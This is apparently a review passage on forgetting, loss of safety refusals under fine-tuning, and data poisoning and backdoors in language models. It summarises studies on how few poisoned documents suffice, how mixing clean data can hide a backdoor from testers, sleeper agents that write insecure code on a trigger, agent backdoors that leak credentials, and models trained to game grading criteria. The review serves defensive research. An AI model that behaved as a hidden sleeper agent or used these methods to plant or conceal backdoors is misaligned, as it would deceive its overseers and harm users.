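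The weight changes fit this result. The first 150 steps of the new training moved the weights along nearly the same directions as the original training on the questions, and largely reversed the changes that training had made. Keeping the lowest layers fixed raised final accuracy on the old questions from 11% to 44%, while the other methods that stored no old data reached at most 22%.

A model can regain its refusals as quickly as it loses them. Zheng and colleagues fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model on ten examples chosen to break its safety training, and its safety score fell from 100% to 0%. Training on ten harmful requests paired with refusals then raised the score to about 99%. The score covers only responses to harmful requests, so a model that refused everything would also do well. Still, ten examples could hardly have taught the model from scratch to recognise the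 many kinds of harm in the test. *Real Time Detection and Quantitative Analysis of Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2025) argues that such behaviour is easy to lose and to restore because it depends on the first few tokens.

More practice does not necessarily make a skill last. *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* (2026) compares models drilled on repeated solutions to reasoning problems with models that saw the solutions about once. After twenty further updates on answers without reasoning, the drilled models lost about 70 points of accuracy, while the original model lost no more than 4.2. Quadrupling the drilled models' token limit recovered little of the lost accuracy. Refusals drilled from a small set of examples might be similarly fragile, which would fit Huang and colleagues' finding that safety training on narrow data wore off faster.

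### What predicts how much a model forgets?

Of the quantities that Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) tested in *RL's Razor*, the KL divergence between the old and new models' predictions on the new task best predicted forgetting across training methods. In a small network that learned to sort digits into odd and even, it accounted for 96% of the variation in how much the network forgot about classifying clothes. Measures of how far the weights had moved accounted for only 34% to 58%. A measure weighted by Fisher information, which elastic weight consolidation also uses, was among those at 58%. In language models, KL divergence accounted for 71% of the variation in forgetting.

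A developer can therefore estimate forgetting during fine-tuning without access to the old data. The measure also helps explain why reinforcement learning harmed old abilities less than supervised fine-tuning did. Shenfeld and colleagues trained the 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 assistant on mathematics, science questions and tool use with each method. Among models with equal scores on the new task, those trained by reinforcement learning had smaller drops in their scores on tests of general knowledge, common sense and programming.

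Reinforcement learning trains a model on answers that it already produces, whereas supervised data may contain answers that it would rarely give. Suppose a model answers a question correctly in one wording 60% of the time, correctly in another wording 5% of the time, and wrongly the rest of the time. Rewarding every correct answer raises the shares of the two correct wordings to 92% and 8%, which keeps their ratio the same. Training on a supervised dataset that contains only the second wording pushes its share towards 100%. Both models end up always answering correctly, but the KL divergence of the new predictions from the old ones is −ln 0.65, or 0.43, in the first case and −ln 0.05, or 3.0, in the second, which is about seven times as large.

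How much a model forgets seems to depend more on the answers it is trained on than on the training algorithm. When Shenfeld and colleagues trained the digit network on supervised labels calculated to minimize the KL divergence, it forgot even less than with reinforcement learning.

Their tests of old abilities did not include refusing dangerous requests. Microsoft's experiment showed that reinforcement learning can weaken refusals. A small change in a model's overall predictions may be enough to do this if the change is concentrated in the first words of a reply.

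The number of trained weights predicts forgetting less reliably. LoRA trains relatively few weights, and Biderman and colleagues found in 2024 that it learned less and forgot less. Marek and colleagues found that it learned less but forgot more when they fine-tuned a 205-million-parameter model on 10 million tokens of mathematical text. However, they used the same low learning rate for every method, which probably put LoRA at a disadvantage.

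The learning rate has a clearer effect. Rofin and colleagues fine-tuned four models with 1 billion parameters at several rates. Among runs that fitted the new data equally well, models trained at higher rates lost more general ability, and their internal activations changed more. But training takes longer at lower rates. In Marek and colleagues' experiments, once the rate was low, halving it doubled the number of steps needed without further reducing forgetting.

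### Some refusals disappear first

Safety training wears off unevenly. *Vulnerability-Aware Alignment* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the VAA defence, tracked individual safety examples while a model trained on other data. It counted an example as forgotten if the model first answered it safely but gave a harmful answer at any later check.

The researchers first fine-tuned the model to judge whether film reviews were positive, with harmful examples making up 0%, 10% or 20% of the data. The model forgot roughly twice as many safety examples with harmful data as without it, and the number was similar at 10% and 20%. It forgot many of the same examples each time. The forgotten examples also overlapped heavily when the task was mathematics or sorting news stories, even though the harmful examples differed.

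The examples the model forgot tended to be of kinds that were scarce in the safety data, and its loss on them rose more when its weights shifted. Chen and colleagues suggest that common examples dominate safety training, so the model learns the rare ones less securely. Since the model tends to forget the same examples across tasks, a developer can find many of them in a trial run before releasing it.

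An average safety score can hide such losses. Suppose a model refuses all 1,000 harmful prompts in a test, 900 involving common kinds of harm and 100 involving rare ones. If fine-tuning removes 2% of the refusals for common harms and 60% for rare ones, the average score falls only from 100% to 92.2%.

### Why abilities outlast refusals

A model usually keeps its broad abilities after a small fine-tuning run but often loses its refusals, as Guo and colleagues showed by comparing refusals with science questions. General knowledge takes much more training to wear down, as in Luo and colleagues' sequence of five tasks, and some of what seems lost even then may be recoverable.

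Part of the difference may come from which earlier skills the model practices during fine-tuning. Mathematics problems still require grammar, common facts and step-by-step reasoning, so fine-tuning on them works as a partial replay of pretraining. Ordinary task data contains hardly any dangerous requests, so the model gets almost no practice in refusing them.

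## Do more clean data and larger models dilute poisoned data?

In most experiments, extra clean data has done little to stop a backdoor, and larger models have often learned bad behaviour from fewer examples than smaller models. Clean data might be expected to dilute the poison because, when harmful examples make up only a small part of a dataset, the rest continues to train the model on its normal behaviour. Larger models might be expected to be better protected because they usually train on more text.

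### The number of poisoned documents

Souly and colleagues ran the largest test of dilution in pretraining. Their backdoor made a model write gibberish whenever a rare phrase appeared. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently. They also trained the two smallest models on half and twice that amount, so the datasets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. Each dataset contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, scattered at random. They trained every combination with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

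An attack counted as successful if the trigger raised the model's perplexity by more than 50. Perplexity is low for predictable text and very high for gibberish. At every model size, the attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200.

The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the usual dataset for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. If the percentage of poisoned data had determined the outcome, the largest model would have needed more than 20 times as many poisoned documents as the smallest.

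The number of poisoned documents needed may still have grown a little. Since 100 documents always failed and 250 always worked, the threshold could have risen by a factor of up to 2.5 while the datasets grew 43-fold. Even that growth would give current models little protection. If it continued as a fixed power of dataset size, poisoning a model with 15.1 trillion tokens of pretraining, like the K2-Horizon flagship, would take about 670 documents. This is a rough estimate, extrapolated a long way from one simple backdoor.

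In most of these runs, the models with more clean data were also larger. Larger models can learn from fewer examples, which might have hidden a real dilution effect. Souly and colleagues therefore kept model size fixed in further experiments, in which they resumed the pretraining of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the poison rate from 0.1% to 5%, but the attack's success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen.

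They also tested whether longer pretraining protects a model. They took copies of Pythia saved after 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 batches of clean text, and trained each copy on batches of pure poison at the same learning rate. After four batches, all three had learned the backdoor well. Four times as much earlier training gave no visible protection, as expected if the way gradient descent changes the weights does not depend on how much evidence produced them.

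Fine-tuning gave a similar result. Here the backdoor made the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 assistant comply with dangerous requests that it would otherwise refuse. For a given number of poisoned examples, the backdoor worked about as well whether the dataset also contained 1,000 or 100,000 harmless ones. The pattern was the same for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

### Why the number of training steps may matter

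Besides the total number of poisoned texts, their share of each poisoned batch also mattered slightly. That share was 10%, 25% or 50% in different Pythia runs, and when it was higher, the backdoor attack needed more poisoned texts to work. Souly and colleagues suggest that a model needs a certain number of successive gradient steps on poisoned data, and that packing the poison into fewer steps makes it less effective.

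The optimiser may be part of the reason. Under plain gradient descent, 100 poisoned texts in one batch would at first move the weights about as far as the same texts spread over 100 batches. But optimisers such as Adam rescale the gradient, so a batch with 100 times as many poisoned texts does not produce a step 100 times as large. Spreading the texts out also lets each step build on the one before.

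If this hypothesis is right, it helps explain why adding clean data does so little to dilute the poison. When 250 poisoned documents are scattered through a long pretraining run, most land in different batches, so roughly 250 training steps include some poison. Doubling the clean text lengthens the gaps between those steps but keeps their number about the same. The backdoor could fade during the gaps, but in the Pythia experiments it faded only slowly under clean training.

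Souly and colleagues present the idea as a hypothesis for others to test. They also expect packing to matter little in real attacks, where several poisoned texts would rarely fall in the same batch.

### Which clean data opposes the poison?

Clean data can counteract poisoned data only if it affects what the model does in the same situation. The gibberish backdoor works because no clean document shows what should follow the trigger, as with the unusual phrase in the earlier counting example.

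The same goes for most of the clean data in the fine-tuning experiment. The 1,000 to 100,000 extra examples were harmless requests, which contain little information about how to answer dangerous ones. The dataset also contained dangerous requests without the trigger, followed by refusals, but always exactly as many as there were poisoned examples. The experiment therefore shows that unrelated data does not dilute this backdoor, but not whether a large surplus of refusals would.

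Poisoning a model without a trigger is harder, because the poisoned data must change behaviour that the clean examples keep reinforcing. Scaria, Kennedy and Subramani (2025), in *Sensitivity of Small Language Models to Fine-Tuning Data Contamination*, fine-tuned 23 models of 270 million to 4 billion parameters on about 11,000 instructions, after corrupting the answers to 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of them. One type of corruption replaced each answer with the answer to a different question. With a quarter of the answers replaced, the models still answered about 80% of test questions correctly. Their responses became almost completely irrelevant only when all the answers were replaced.

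Dilution worked much less well when the corrupted answers were written backwards. When a quarter of the training answers were reversed, the models reversed nearly all of their own answers, rather than the quarter or so expected if they had matched their data. So even without a trigger, the share of bad behaviour can be much larger than the share of bad data.

Base models tend to continue harmful requests with harmful text even without poisoning, so Souly and colleagues could not have told during pretraining whether a backdoor for harmful compliance had worked. They chose backdoors that produce gibberish or switch the output language because both behaviors are abnormal at every stage of training.

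Both of those behaviours are also simple, and a more complicated one may need more poisoned data. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) tried to plant a backdoor that would make a 4-billion-parameter agent misuse its tools. They did 161 fine-tuning runs with different mixtures of data. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples succeeded, even when nearly half of the dataset was poisoned, and the poison rate did not predict success.

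Backdoors planted in pretraining have also failed when the poison rate was low. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter model was trained on 100 billion tokens. At poison rates of 0.01% and 0.0005%, the trigger worked on at most 1.4% of prompts after post-training. The higher rate is about 10 million tokens, roughly 24 times as much poisoned text as in the 250 documents. The model may never have learned the behaviour, or post-training may have removed it. Souly and colleagues measured their pretraining backdoors before any realistic post-training, and the backdoors did not survive post-training in their own small-scale tests. Their 250 documents are enough to plant a simple behaviour, but it may not last through post-training.

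### Why a small share can be enough

*Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) offers one theoretical reason why a small amount of poisoned data is enough to backdoor a neural network. It analyses a classifier that sorts points into two groups. The attacker takes a fraction π of one group, moves those points a distance α in a chosen direction, and gives them the wrong label. The distance α represents how strong and noticeable the trigger is.

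If a classifier has fixed features and can only adjust their weights, the poison shifts those weights by an amount proportional to πα. At test time, the trigger moves an input by α in the direction of that shift, so the total effect is proportional to πα². A network that can learn new features can build a detector for the trigger. The detector's response grows as α² both in training and at test time, so the total effect is proportional to πα⁴.

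If the attacker cuts the poison to one ten-thousandth, the trigger has to be 100 times as strong to fool the classifier with fixed features, but only 10 times as strong to fool the one that learns features. In both cases, accuracy on clean inputs barely changes. In experiments on three image datasets, the attacker had the same advantage when networks learned features.

Seddik and Seddik describe their result as consistent with the near-constant count of poisoned samples, but it does not predict that the count stays nearly constant. In both formulas, a smaller π weakens an attack whose trigger stays the same. Souly and colleagues kept the trigger fixed and saw no such weakening. The theory explains why learning new features makes backdoors easier to plant, but something else, perhaps the number of gradient steps, must explain why more clean data hinders the attacker so little.

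### When clean data strengthens the poison

Clean examples can even help hide a backdoor. In agent experiments by Pallakonda and colleagues, the clean examples kept the bad behaviour tied to its trigger. When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, most of the backdoored models also misbehaved on ordinary requests, which would make them easier to detect.

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found cases where the model hardly learned the behaviour without clean data. In one experiment, they told a copy of Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it produce 5,000 lists of numbers for a user with a particular name. Earlier work had shown that a model can pick up traits from another copy's output even when the output looks unrelated. But a model fine-tuned on only these 5,000 lists never answered in German. A model fine-tuned on the same lists plus 100,000 similar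 ones from the ordinary model, made for other users or for no named user, answered in German 72% of the time if the prompt contained the name, and never otherwise.

The extra training time does not explain this. Training on the original 5,000 lists for the same number of steps still produced no German, and training on 20 times as many poisoned lists with no clean ones produced at most 4% German.

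The same thing happened with misaligned behaviour, though the effect was smaller. The poisoned examples showed an assistant gaming its grading criteria when instructed to. Developers sometimes add such instructions, called inoculation prompts, to training data in the hope that the model will behave well when the instructions are absent. The clean examples were ordinary answers to similar tasks. Clarke and colleagues kept the dataset at 970 examples and varied how many were poisoned.

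| Training data | Misaligned answers under the same instruction |
|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 4.3% |
| All 970 examples poisoned | 6.7% |
| 20% poisoned, 80% clean | 15.7% |

About 194 poisoned examples did more harm than 970. Under an ordinary assistant prompt, the model trained on the mixture gave misaligned answers only 4.5% of the time, so a tester who used only that prompt would have seen nothing unusual.

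The clean data had to resemble the poison to have this effect. When Clarke and colleagues replaced the clean answers with Alpaca's general instructions, the misalignment rate was 9.7%. With school mathematics problems it was 6.0%, no higher than with poison alone. In the German experiment, using only Alpaca as the clean data reduced the rate to 0%. Removing the name from all the examples also stopped the model from learning to answer in German.

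### How contrast can teach a trigger

Clarke and colleagues explain the effect with a small regression model. Every poisoned example has two features, the task (such as continuing a list of numbers) and the trigger (the name), so either could be the one that goes with speaking German. The task takes up much more of the prompt than the name does, so a smaller change to its coefficient fits the data equally well, and regularisation therefore favours the task. In a normal conversation the name may appear but the task does not, so the language model answers in English.

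Clean examples contain the same task without any sign of the trait. They rule out the task as the explanation, which leaves only the name. On conversational prompts that include the trigger, the predicted strength of the trait is

L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q × n_c))

Here n_p is the number of poisoned examples and n_c the number of clean ones. The similarity q is 1 if the clean examples involve exactly the same task and 0 if they are unrelated. The constants a and c express how strongly regularisation holds back the coefficients for the task and the trigger. With the paper's illustrative values of 50 for a and 1,500 for c, the formula gives:

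| Poisoned examples | Clean examples | Similarity q | Predicted strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0 | not applicable | 3% |
| 5,000 | 5,000 | 1 | 63% |
| 5,000 | 100,000 | 1 | 76% |
| 5,000 | 100,000 | 0 | 3% |
| 500 | 100,000 | 1 | 25% |

In this model, clean data of the right kind helps the poison take effect but cannot replace the poison. The last row shows why a minimum amount of poison is necessary. In the experiment, Qwen3-8B began to learn the German backdoor at about 500 poisoned examples alongside 100,000 clean ones.

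The formula does not fit all the results. It predicts that poison alone never has much effect, yet a 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model learned the German backdoor from 50,000 poisoned examples with no clean data. It also predicts that more clean data of the same kind can only strengthen the backdoor, but the German backdoor grew weaker again once the poison was so rare that an average batch contained less than one poisoned example.

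That limit matters for pretraining, where poisoned documents would normally be far rarer than one per batch. Clarke and colleagues did not test pretraining, and they used only two fairly small models besides a small image classifier, so it is too early to say that a larger web corpus would strengthen poison. The practical lesson is clearer for fine-tuning, where a developer could train on suspicious data alone, find nothing wrong, and then create a backdoor by mixing it with good data of the same kind.

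This result does not conflict with Souly and colleagues' finding. Their fine-tuning datasets always included refusals of dangerous requests that lacked the trigger, so the model had a clear contrast to learn from at every dataset size. The additional clean examples were mostly unrelated to the backdoor and made little difference.

### Damage to general quality

Dilution offers more protection if the poison makes a model worse at everything. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, pretrained models on data with different shares of corrupted text and compared each with a clean model of the same design. They measured how much worse the poisoned model predicted clean text. For a poison rate ε, the relative increase in perplexity roughly followed

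Δ ≈ C × ε^a

The exponent a determines how much dilution helps. Cutting the poison rate to a tenth cuts the damage to a tenth if a is 1, and to a hundredth if a is 2. The measured exponents were not whole numbers, and they changed with model size and training time, although a simple argument gives 2. A small amount of poison moves the best weights by a distance proportional to ε, and near a smooth minimum the loss rises with the square of that distance.

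To explain this, Halder and colleagues solved a simplified regression problem in which rare examples have extremely large values, which the learner clips. Clipping harder limits the damage from poison but throws away more of the useful information in rare clean examples. The researchers worked out how the damage shrinks with ε at the best clipping level.

The answer depends on how much clean data there is for each feature. If clean data is scarce, poison affects only a few features, but on those features there is too little clean data to outweigh it. Reducing the poison means that fewer features suffer, while each one that does suffers just as badly. If clean data is plentiful, every feature sees a little poison and a lot of clean data, so the error on each one is small and shrinks as the poison rate falls. The two exponents are

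q/(q + 2) with scarce data, and 2 − 2/q with plentiful data

where q is now a measure of how rare extreme values are. For q = 2, the exponents are 0.5 and 1. Cutting the poison rate to a hundredth would then reduce the damage to a tenth if clean data were scarce, and to a hundredth if it were plentiful.

A backdoor resembles an extreme version of the scarce case, because there is no clean data for inputs with the trigger. This would explain why a web corpus can be large enough to dilute general noise and still leave a model vulnerable to 250 poisoned documents. The comparison is only an analogy, though, because Halder and colleagues did not study backdoors.

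In their pretraining runs, C and the exponent a both increased with model size at comparable stages of training. Larger models were therefore damaged more at high poison rates, but the damage fell faster as the rate dropped. Their theory also suggests that longer training should lower a from about 1 towards 0 in small models and raise it above 1 in large ones. With a near 0, reducing the poison rate would no longer help much. This prediction depends on assumptions about the shape of the loss that they checked in a model with 168 million parameters, far smaller than any current assistant.

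### Are larger models easier to poison?

Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, fine-tuned versions of the T5 language model with 770 million, 3 billion and 11 billion parameters. Their results were mixed on whether larger models resist poisoning better. One attack made the models treat any text containing a certain phrase as positive. With 100 poisoned examples among roughly 5,000, the 3-billion-parameter model misjudged negative texts more than twice as often as the smallest one. The 3-billion-parameter model was wrong almost every time, so the largest model could not do much worse.

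The other attack was meant to make the models fail at any task when the phrase appeared. The smallest model's average score fell by 36.9 points and the largest model's by 25.0. Size may have helped because the attack had to disrupt many different skills, and the larger model was better at them. But in the sentiment attack, a model's ability to apply what it had learned to new tasks helped the attacker.

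Wan and colleagues also gave positive associations to a plainly insulting phrase. About 100 poisoned examples were enough, even though the attack had to overwrite what they describe as an "immense" prior from pretraining. But the models learned the poison more slowly than their real tasks. In the 3-billion-parameter model, stopping after two passes through the data instead of ten cut the success rate of the sentiment attack from 92.8% to 21.4%, while accuracy on clean data fell by 4.5%.

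Bowen and colleagues studied 24 models from eight families, partly because they considered three sizes from a single family too few to settle the question. The poisoned examples were compliant answers to dangerous requests, politically slanted answers, or code that was insecure only when the prompt gave a certain year. Each dataset contained 25 to 100 poisoned examples, or none in the comparison runs.

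They estimated the effect of model size while controlling for model family and poison rate. If they used natural logarithms, a model ten times as large learned about 0.15 more harmfulness on a scale from 0 to 1. The equivalent figures were 0.09 for political slant and 0.06 for insecure code, though the insecure code result could easily have been chance. In an exploratory check, they found no sign that the trend depended on the poison rate, but the lowest rate they tested was 0.5%, about 3,000 times the rate at which 250 documents corrupted Souly and colleagues' largest model.

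Gemma 2 is the probable exception. Its larger versions learned less from the harmful and slanted data, though the result for insecure code was unclear. Bowen and colleagues suggest that distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one, may be responsible. But the 2-billion-parameter version was more vulnerable than other models of its size, which would be enough to reverse the trend within the family even if the larger versions were not especially robust.

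More recent backdoor experiments suggest that model size has a modest effect. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026), a reliable backdoor took about 23 poisoned examples in a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model and 15 or fewer in the 7-billion-parameter version. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) reports that Gemma 3 models from 270 million to 12 billion parameters could all learn its backdoor, and that 90 examples gave a success rate of about 91% in the 4-billion-parameter model.

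Scaria and colleagues found that the effect of model size depended on the type of corruption. Larger models were consistently better at learning to give answers that contradicted the facts or the instructions. For reversed text, the model family mattered more than size. The lowest contamination level was 25%, or about 2,800 bad examples, so the results apply more to badly damaged datasets than to an attacker with a few hundred documents.

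Its accuracy scores for reversed text are also easy to misread, because the researchers restored each answer to normal word order before grading it. With a quarter of the data in reversed word order, accuracy rose from 19.6% in the smallest of the three Qwen2.5 models they tested to 51.2% in the largest. The larger model may have resisted the damage better, or it may have been better at writing correct answers backwards.

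### Size, pretraining and ability

Larger models have often trained on more text than smaller ones, and they are normally more capable. Size, additional training text and greater capability could each make a model learn bad behaviour faster, and most of the studies vary all three together.

The amount of pretraining alone does not seem to matter much for a simple backdoor. Souly and colleagues poisoned copies of Pythia that were the same size but had different amounts of pretraining, and they all learned the backdoor about equally fast. Ji and colleagues' elasticity experiments, however, reversed behaviour that fine-tuning had just taught, and TinyLlama models with more pretraining lost that behaviour faster. Both results may be right, since learning a backdoor is different from losing a recently learned behaviour.

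The harmfulness score that Bowen and colleagues used can also make a more capable model look easier to change, because the score rises when an answer is more specific and convincing. Suppose a small and a large model both refuse every dangerous request before fine-tuning and comply with half of them afterwards. The large model will score higher because its answers are better, and subtracting the starting scores will not correct for this, since both started at zero. The score is still a reasonable measure of danger.

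Bowen and colleagues also suggest that safety training may be easier to undo in larger models. To test this, they propose comparing how quickly models of different sizes learn harmful and harmless behaviour. If larger models learn both faster, the cause is probably a general ability to learn from few examples. If their advantage is greater for harmful behaviour, less durable safety training is a better explanation. Their own results hint at the general ability, because larger models also learned political slant faster, and models do not normally refuse to produce that.

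The effect of safety and instruction training also varies between models, and this training does not reliably protect against corrupted data. Scaria and colleagues found that when a quarter of the answers were spelled backwards, the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 base model scored 47.0% and its instruction-tuned version scored 0.25%. For the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3, the instruction-tuned version did slightly better than the base model, at 2.03% against 0.35%.

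Researchers could separate the effect of model size from that of ability by comparing models of different sizes that predict text equally well, as Marek and colleagues did when they studied forgetting. However, a larger model reaches a given loss with less pretraining, so the models would still differ in their amount of training. Adding models of one size with different amounts of pretraining would separate the effect of size from that of training. None of these poisoning studies combined the two comparisons.

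## Does clean training remove what was planted earlier?

If early training makes a model resist later data, that resistance also protects anything harmful the model learned from the early data. An attacker who poisons web text usually has no influence over post-training, where developers use smaller and more carefully chosen datasets, so the attack matters only if its effects survive this clean training.

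Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, were the first to test whether clean training removes earlier poisoning in models pretrained from scratch. They trained models of 604 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, then turned them into chat assistants with clean supervised fine-tuning and preference training. Three of their four attacks used a trigger meant to make the model write gibberish, repeat its prompt (which may contain private information) or comply with a dangerous request. The fourth had no trigger and was meant to give the model a false belief, such as that the Yangtze is longer than the Nile, or a preference for one company's products.

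All the attacks except the one on refusals had a measurable effect after post-training. Some models wrote gibberish for nearly every prompt that contained the trigger, and normal text otherwise. The attack on refusals failed because the models had never learned to comply with dangerous requests followed by the trigger, not because safety training removed that behaviour. They often responded to such requests with incoherent text. A model with more pretraining might have learned to comply.

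The gibberish attack also survived at a poison rate of 0.001%, or about a million tokens. That is a little over twice as much text as Souly and colleagues used in their 250 documents, and their backdoors did not survive post-training in small-scale tests. Zhang and colleagues wrote their poison as conversations, which may have helped it carry over to a chat assistant.

### Sleeper agents

In earlier work from 2024, Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic backdoored models after pretraining to create "sleeper agents", which behave well until a trigger appears. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), one model wrote secure code when the prompt stated one year and code with security holes when it stated the next. Neither supervised safety training nor reinforcement learning reliably removed the behaviour. Adversarial training, which searches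 for prompts that cause bad behaviour and trains against them, sometimes made the model better at recognising its exact trigger, so prompts that only resembled the trigger were less likely to expose the backdoor.

Larger models also kept their backdoors better, according to *Sleeper Agents* (2026), a blog post about the experiment. But Hubinger's team compared sizes only for reinforcement learning, as the replication *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* points out. The replication used Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, which repeated a hostile sentence when they saw a trigger. Some of them had learned their normal behaviour from answers that another model wrote after private reasoning. The researchers then tried to remove the backdoor by fine-tuning the models on ordinary requests, with answers that were either helpful and harmless or in the voice of a pirate.

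| Model | Answers written after reasoning | Optimiser used to plant the backdoor | Effect of ordinary safety training | Effect of pirate training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70B | Yes | Adam | Mostly removed | Removed |
| 70B | No | Adam | Not removed | Removed |
| 70B | Yes | SOAP | Not removed | Removed |
| 8B | Yes | Adam | Not removed | Mostly removed |
| 8B | No | Adam | Not removed | Not removed |

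"Removed" here means only that the hostile sentence stopped appearing. When the researchers trained the pirate models to speak normally again, the backdoor returned. The clean training also reduced the models' general ability by a fair amount.

The backdoor that was hardest to remove was in a small model, which had also received the least backdoor training (37 million tokens, compared with more than 100 million for the others). This is weak evidence against the 2024 result on size, since ordinary safety training easily removed the backdoors from three sleeper agents that other people had built. In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025), clean fine-tuning cut the success rate of a simple backdoor to 0% in a 1.5-billion-parameter model and below 5% in a 1-billion-parameter one.

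The settings of the clean training also mattered. At one learning rate, pirate training stopped the model from producing the hostile sentence in fewer than 32 steps, while at a third of that rate it took more than ten times as many. In some runs of ordinary safety training, the backdoor disappeared early and came back as training continued, so a developer who stopped testing too soon would have missed its return.

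Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, found that clean fine-tuning made a backdoor they had planted in software agents much less effective but did not remove it. The backdoor made an agent send private credentials to an attacker. After 3,000 steps of clean fine-tuning, its success rate had fallen from 100% to 8% in a model with 3 billion parameters, 20% in one with 7 billion and 7% in one with 30 billion. Reinforcement learning on coding tasks then left the rates nearly unchanged, at 7%, 20% and 8%. Each rate comes from 100 prompts, so one percentage point is a single prompt.

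These figures show no steady trend with model size. They are a poor guide to large models, because planting the backdoor had cut the largest model's score on a set of software problems from 33.7% to 6.7%.

### Poisoned pretraining and agents

Model size had a much clearer effect in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. The researchers pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, with 0.1% poison. They then used clean supervised fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning to turn the models into agents that work by typing commands. The backdoor made an agent run a command the attacker had chosen.

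One trigger was a rare string that an attacker would have to place in something the agent reads. The other was an ordinary kind of text that could appear in a user's own request. The table gives average success rates after all the clean training was finished.

| Parameters | Ordinary trigger, at least one success in 32 tries | Ordinary trigger, single try | Rare trigger, at least one success in 32 tries | Rare trigger, single try |
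|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

Counting success over 32 tries makes an attack look much stronger. If the chance of success on each try is p, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)³²

An attack that works 2% of the time would therefore succeed at least once in about 48% of cases. The paper's justification for this measure is that an agent may encounter the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. The measure is reasonable for judging the danger of a widely used agent, but the single-try figures are the right ones to compare with most other studies.

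The trend also varied between training runs. With the ordinary trigger, the three 1.7-billion-parameter models ranged from 24.4% to 83.5% over 32 tries, while the highest result among the smallest models was 30.6%. The trend partly reversed in single runs with less poison. With 50,000 poisoned documents and the rare trigger, a 1.7-billion-parameter model reached 20.8% and a 4-billion-parameter model reached 0.8%, though the larger model had trained on 2.5 times as much text. With 250 poisoned documents, the attack never worked at any size.

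The backdoor worked more often after clean training. In the 4-billion-parameter models, the ordinary trigger's success over 32 tries rose from 30.2% after pretraining to 92.0% after supervised fine-tuning, and later stages barely changed it. A base model has not yet learned to act as an agent, so testing it reveals little about how it would behave as one. The poisoned models also did about as well as clean ones on ordinary tasks, so ability tests would not have revealed the backdoor.

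These results come from poison that described in ordinary prose what an agent does when the trigger is present. The researchers also tried poison that showed the behaviour in example conversations. With the ordinary trigger, the 4-billion-parameter models trained on example conversations produced the behaviour on 3.2% of prompts when given 32 tries, compared with 92.7% for those trained on the prose descriptions. On a single try, the figures were 0.1% and 50.9%.

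The researchers suggest that a model learns a way of responding from examples, which clean conversations can overwrite, but learns something more like a fact about the world from prose. On this account, clean post-training teaches the model how to use its tools but gives it no reason to doubt the fact. The researchers did not test this explanation directly, and the prose documents also came in a wider range of styles, which could also have made a difference. Simple behaviour taught through examples can last, since Zhang and colleagues' gibberish attack used examples and survived clean training.

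### Slanted comments

Poison without a trigger may fade more in larger models. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) studied biased comments that favour one company over a competitor. They estimated that such comments could reach the training data through about 0.13% of the pages in a large web crawl, after the usual filtering. That would be more documents than Wikipedia contributes to the open dataset they examined. They simulated the comments rather than posting them on real websites.

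They then pretrained models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters with known amounts of this text and fine-tuned them on clean conversations. They measured the bias by how often a model gave a higher probability to a sentence favouring the promoted company than to the same sentence with the names swapped. The table shows how much 0.1% poison raised this figure above a clean model's.

| Parameters | Rise before fine-tuning (points) | Rise after fine-tuning (points) | Share kept |
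|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 18.6 | 7.4 | 40% |
| 150 million | 20.1 | 5.6 | 28% |
| 260 million | 19.6 | 4.9 | 25% |
| 709 million | 20.7 | 0.9 | 4% |
| 1.3 billion | 19.0 | 2.6 | 14% |

The larger models kept less of the bias even though they had trained on more poisoned data. Each model trained on about 40 tokens per parameter, so the 0.1% that was poisoned came to about 2.6 million tokens for the smallest model and 52 million for the largest. The test used only 20 held-out items for each of three pairs of companies, so differences of a point or two may be noise, but the overall decline is large enough to take seriously.

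### Does clean data reach the planted behaviour?

The opposite trends may arise because clean data can correct a general preference but does not affect a hidden trigger, which is counted separately, as in the counting program. Fine-tuning on balanced, helpful conversations trains a model on questions like the ones that reveal a bias. If larger models learn more from each example, they would unlearn the bias faster and still keep the backdoor.

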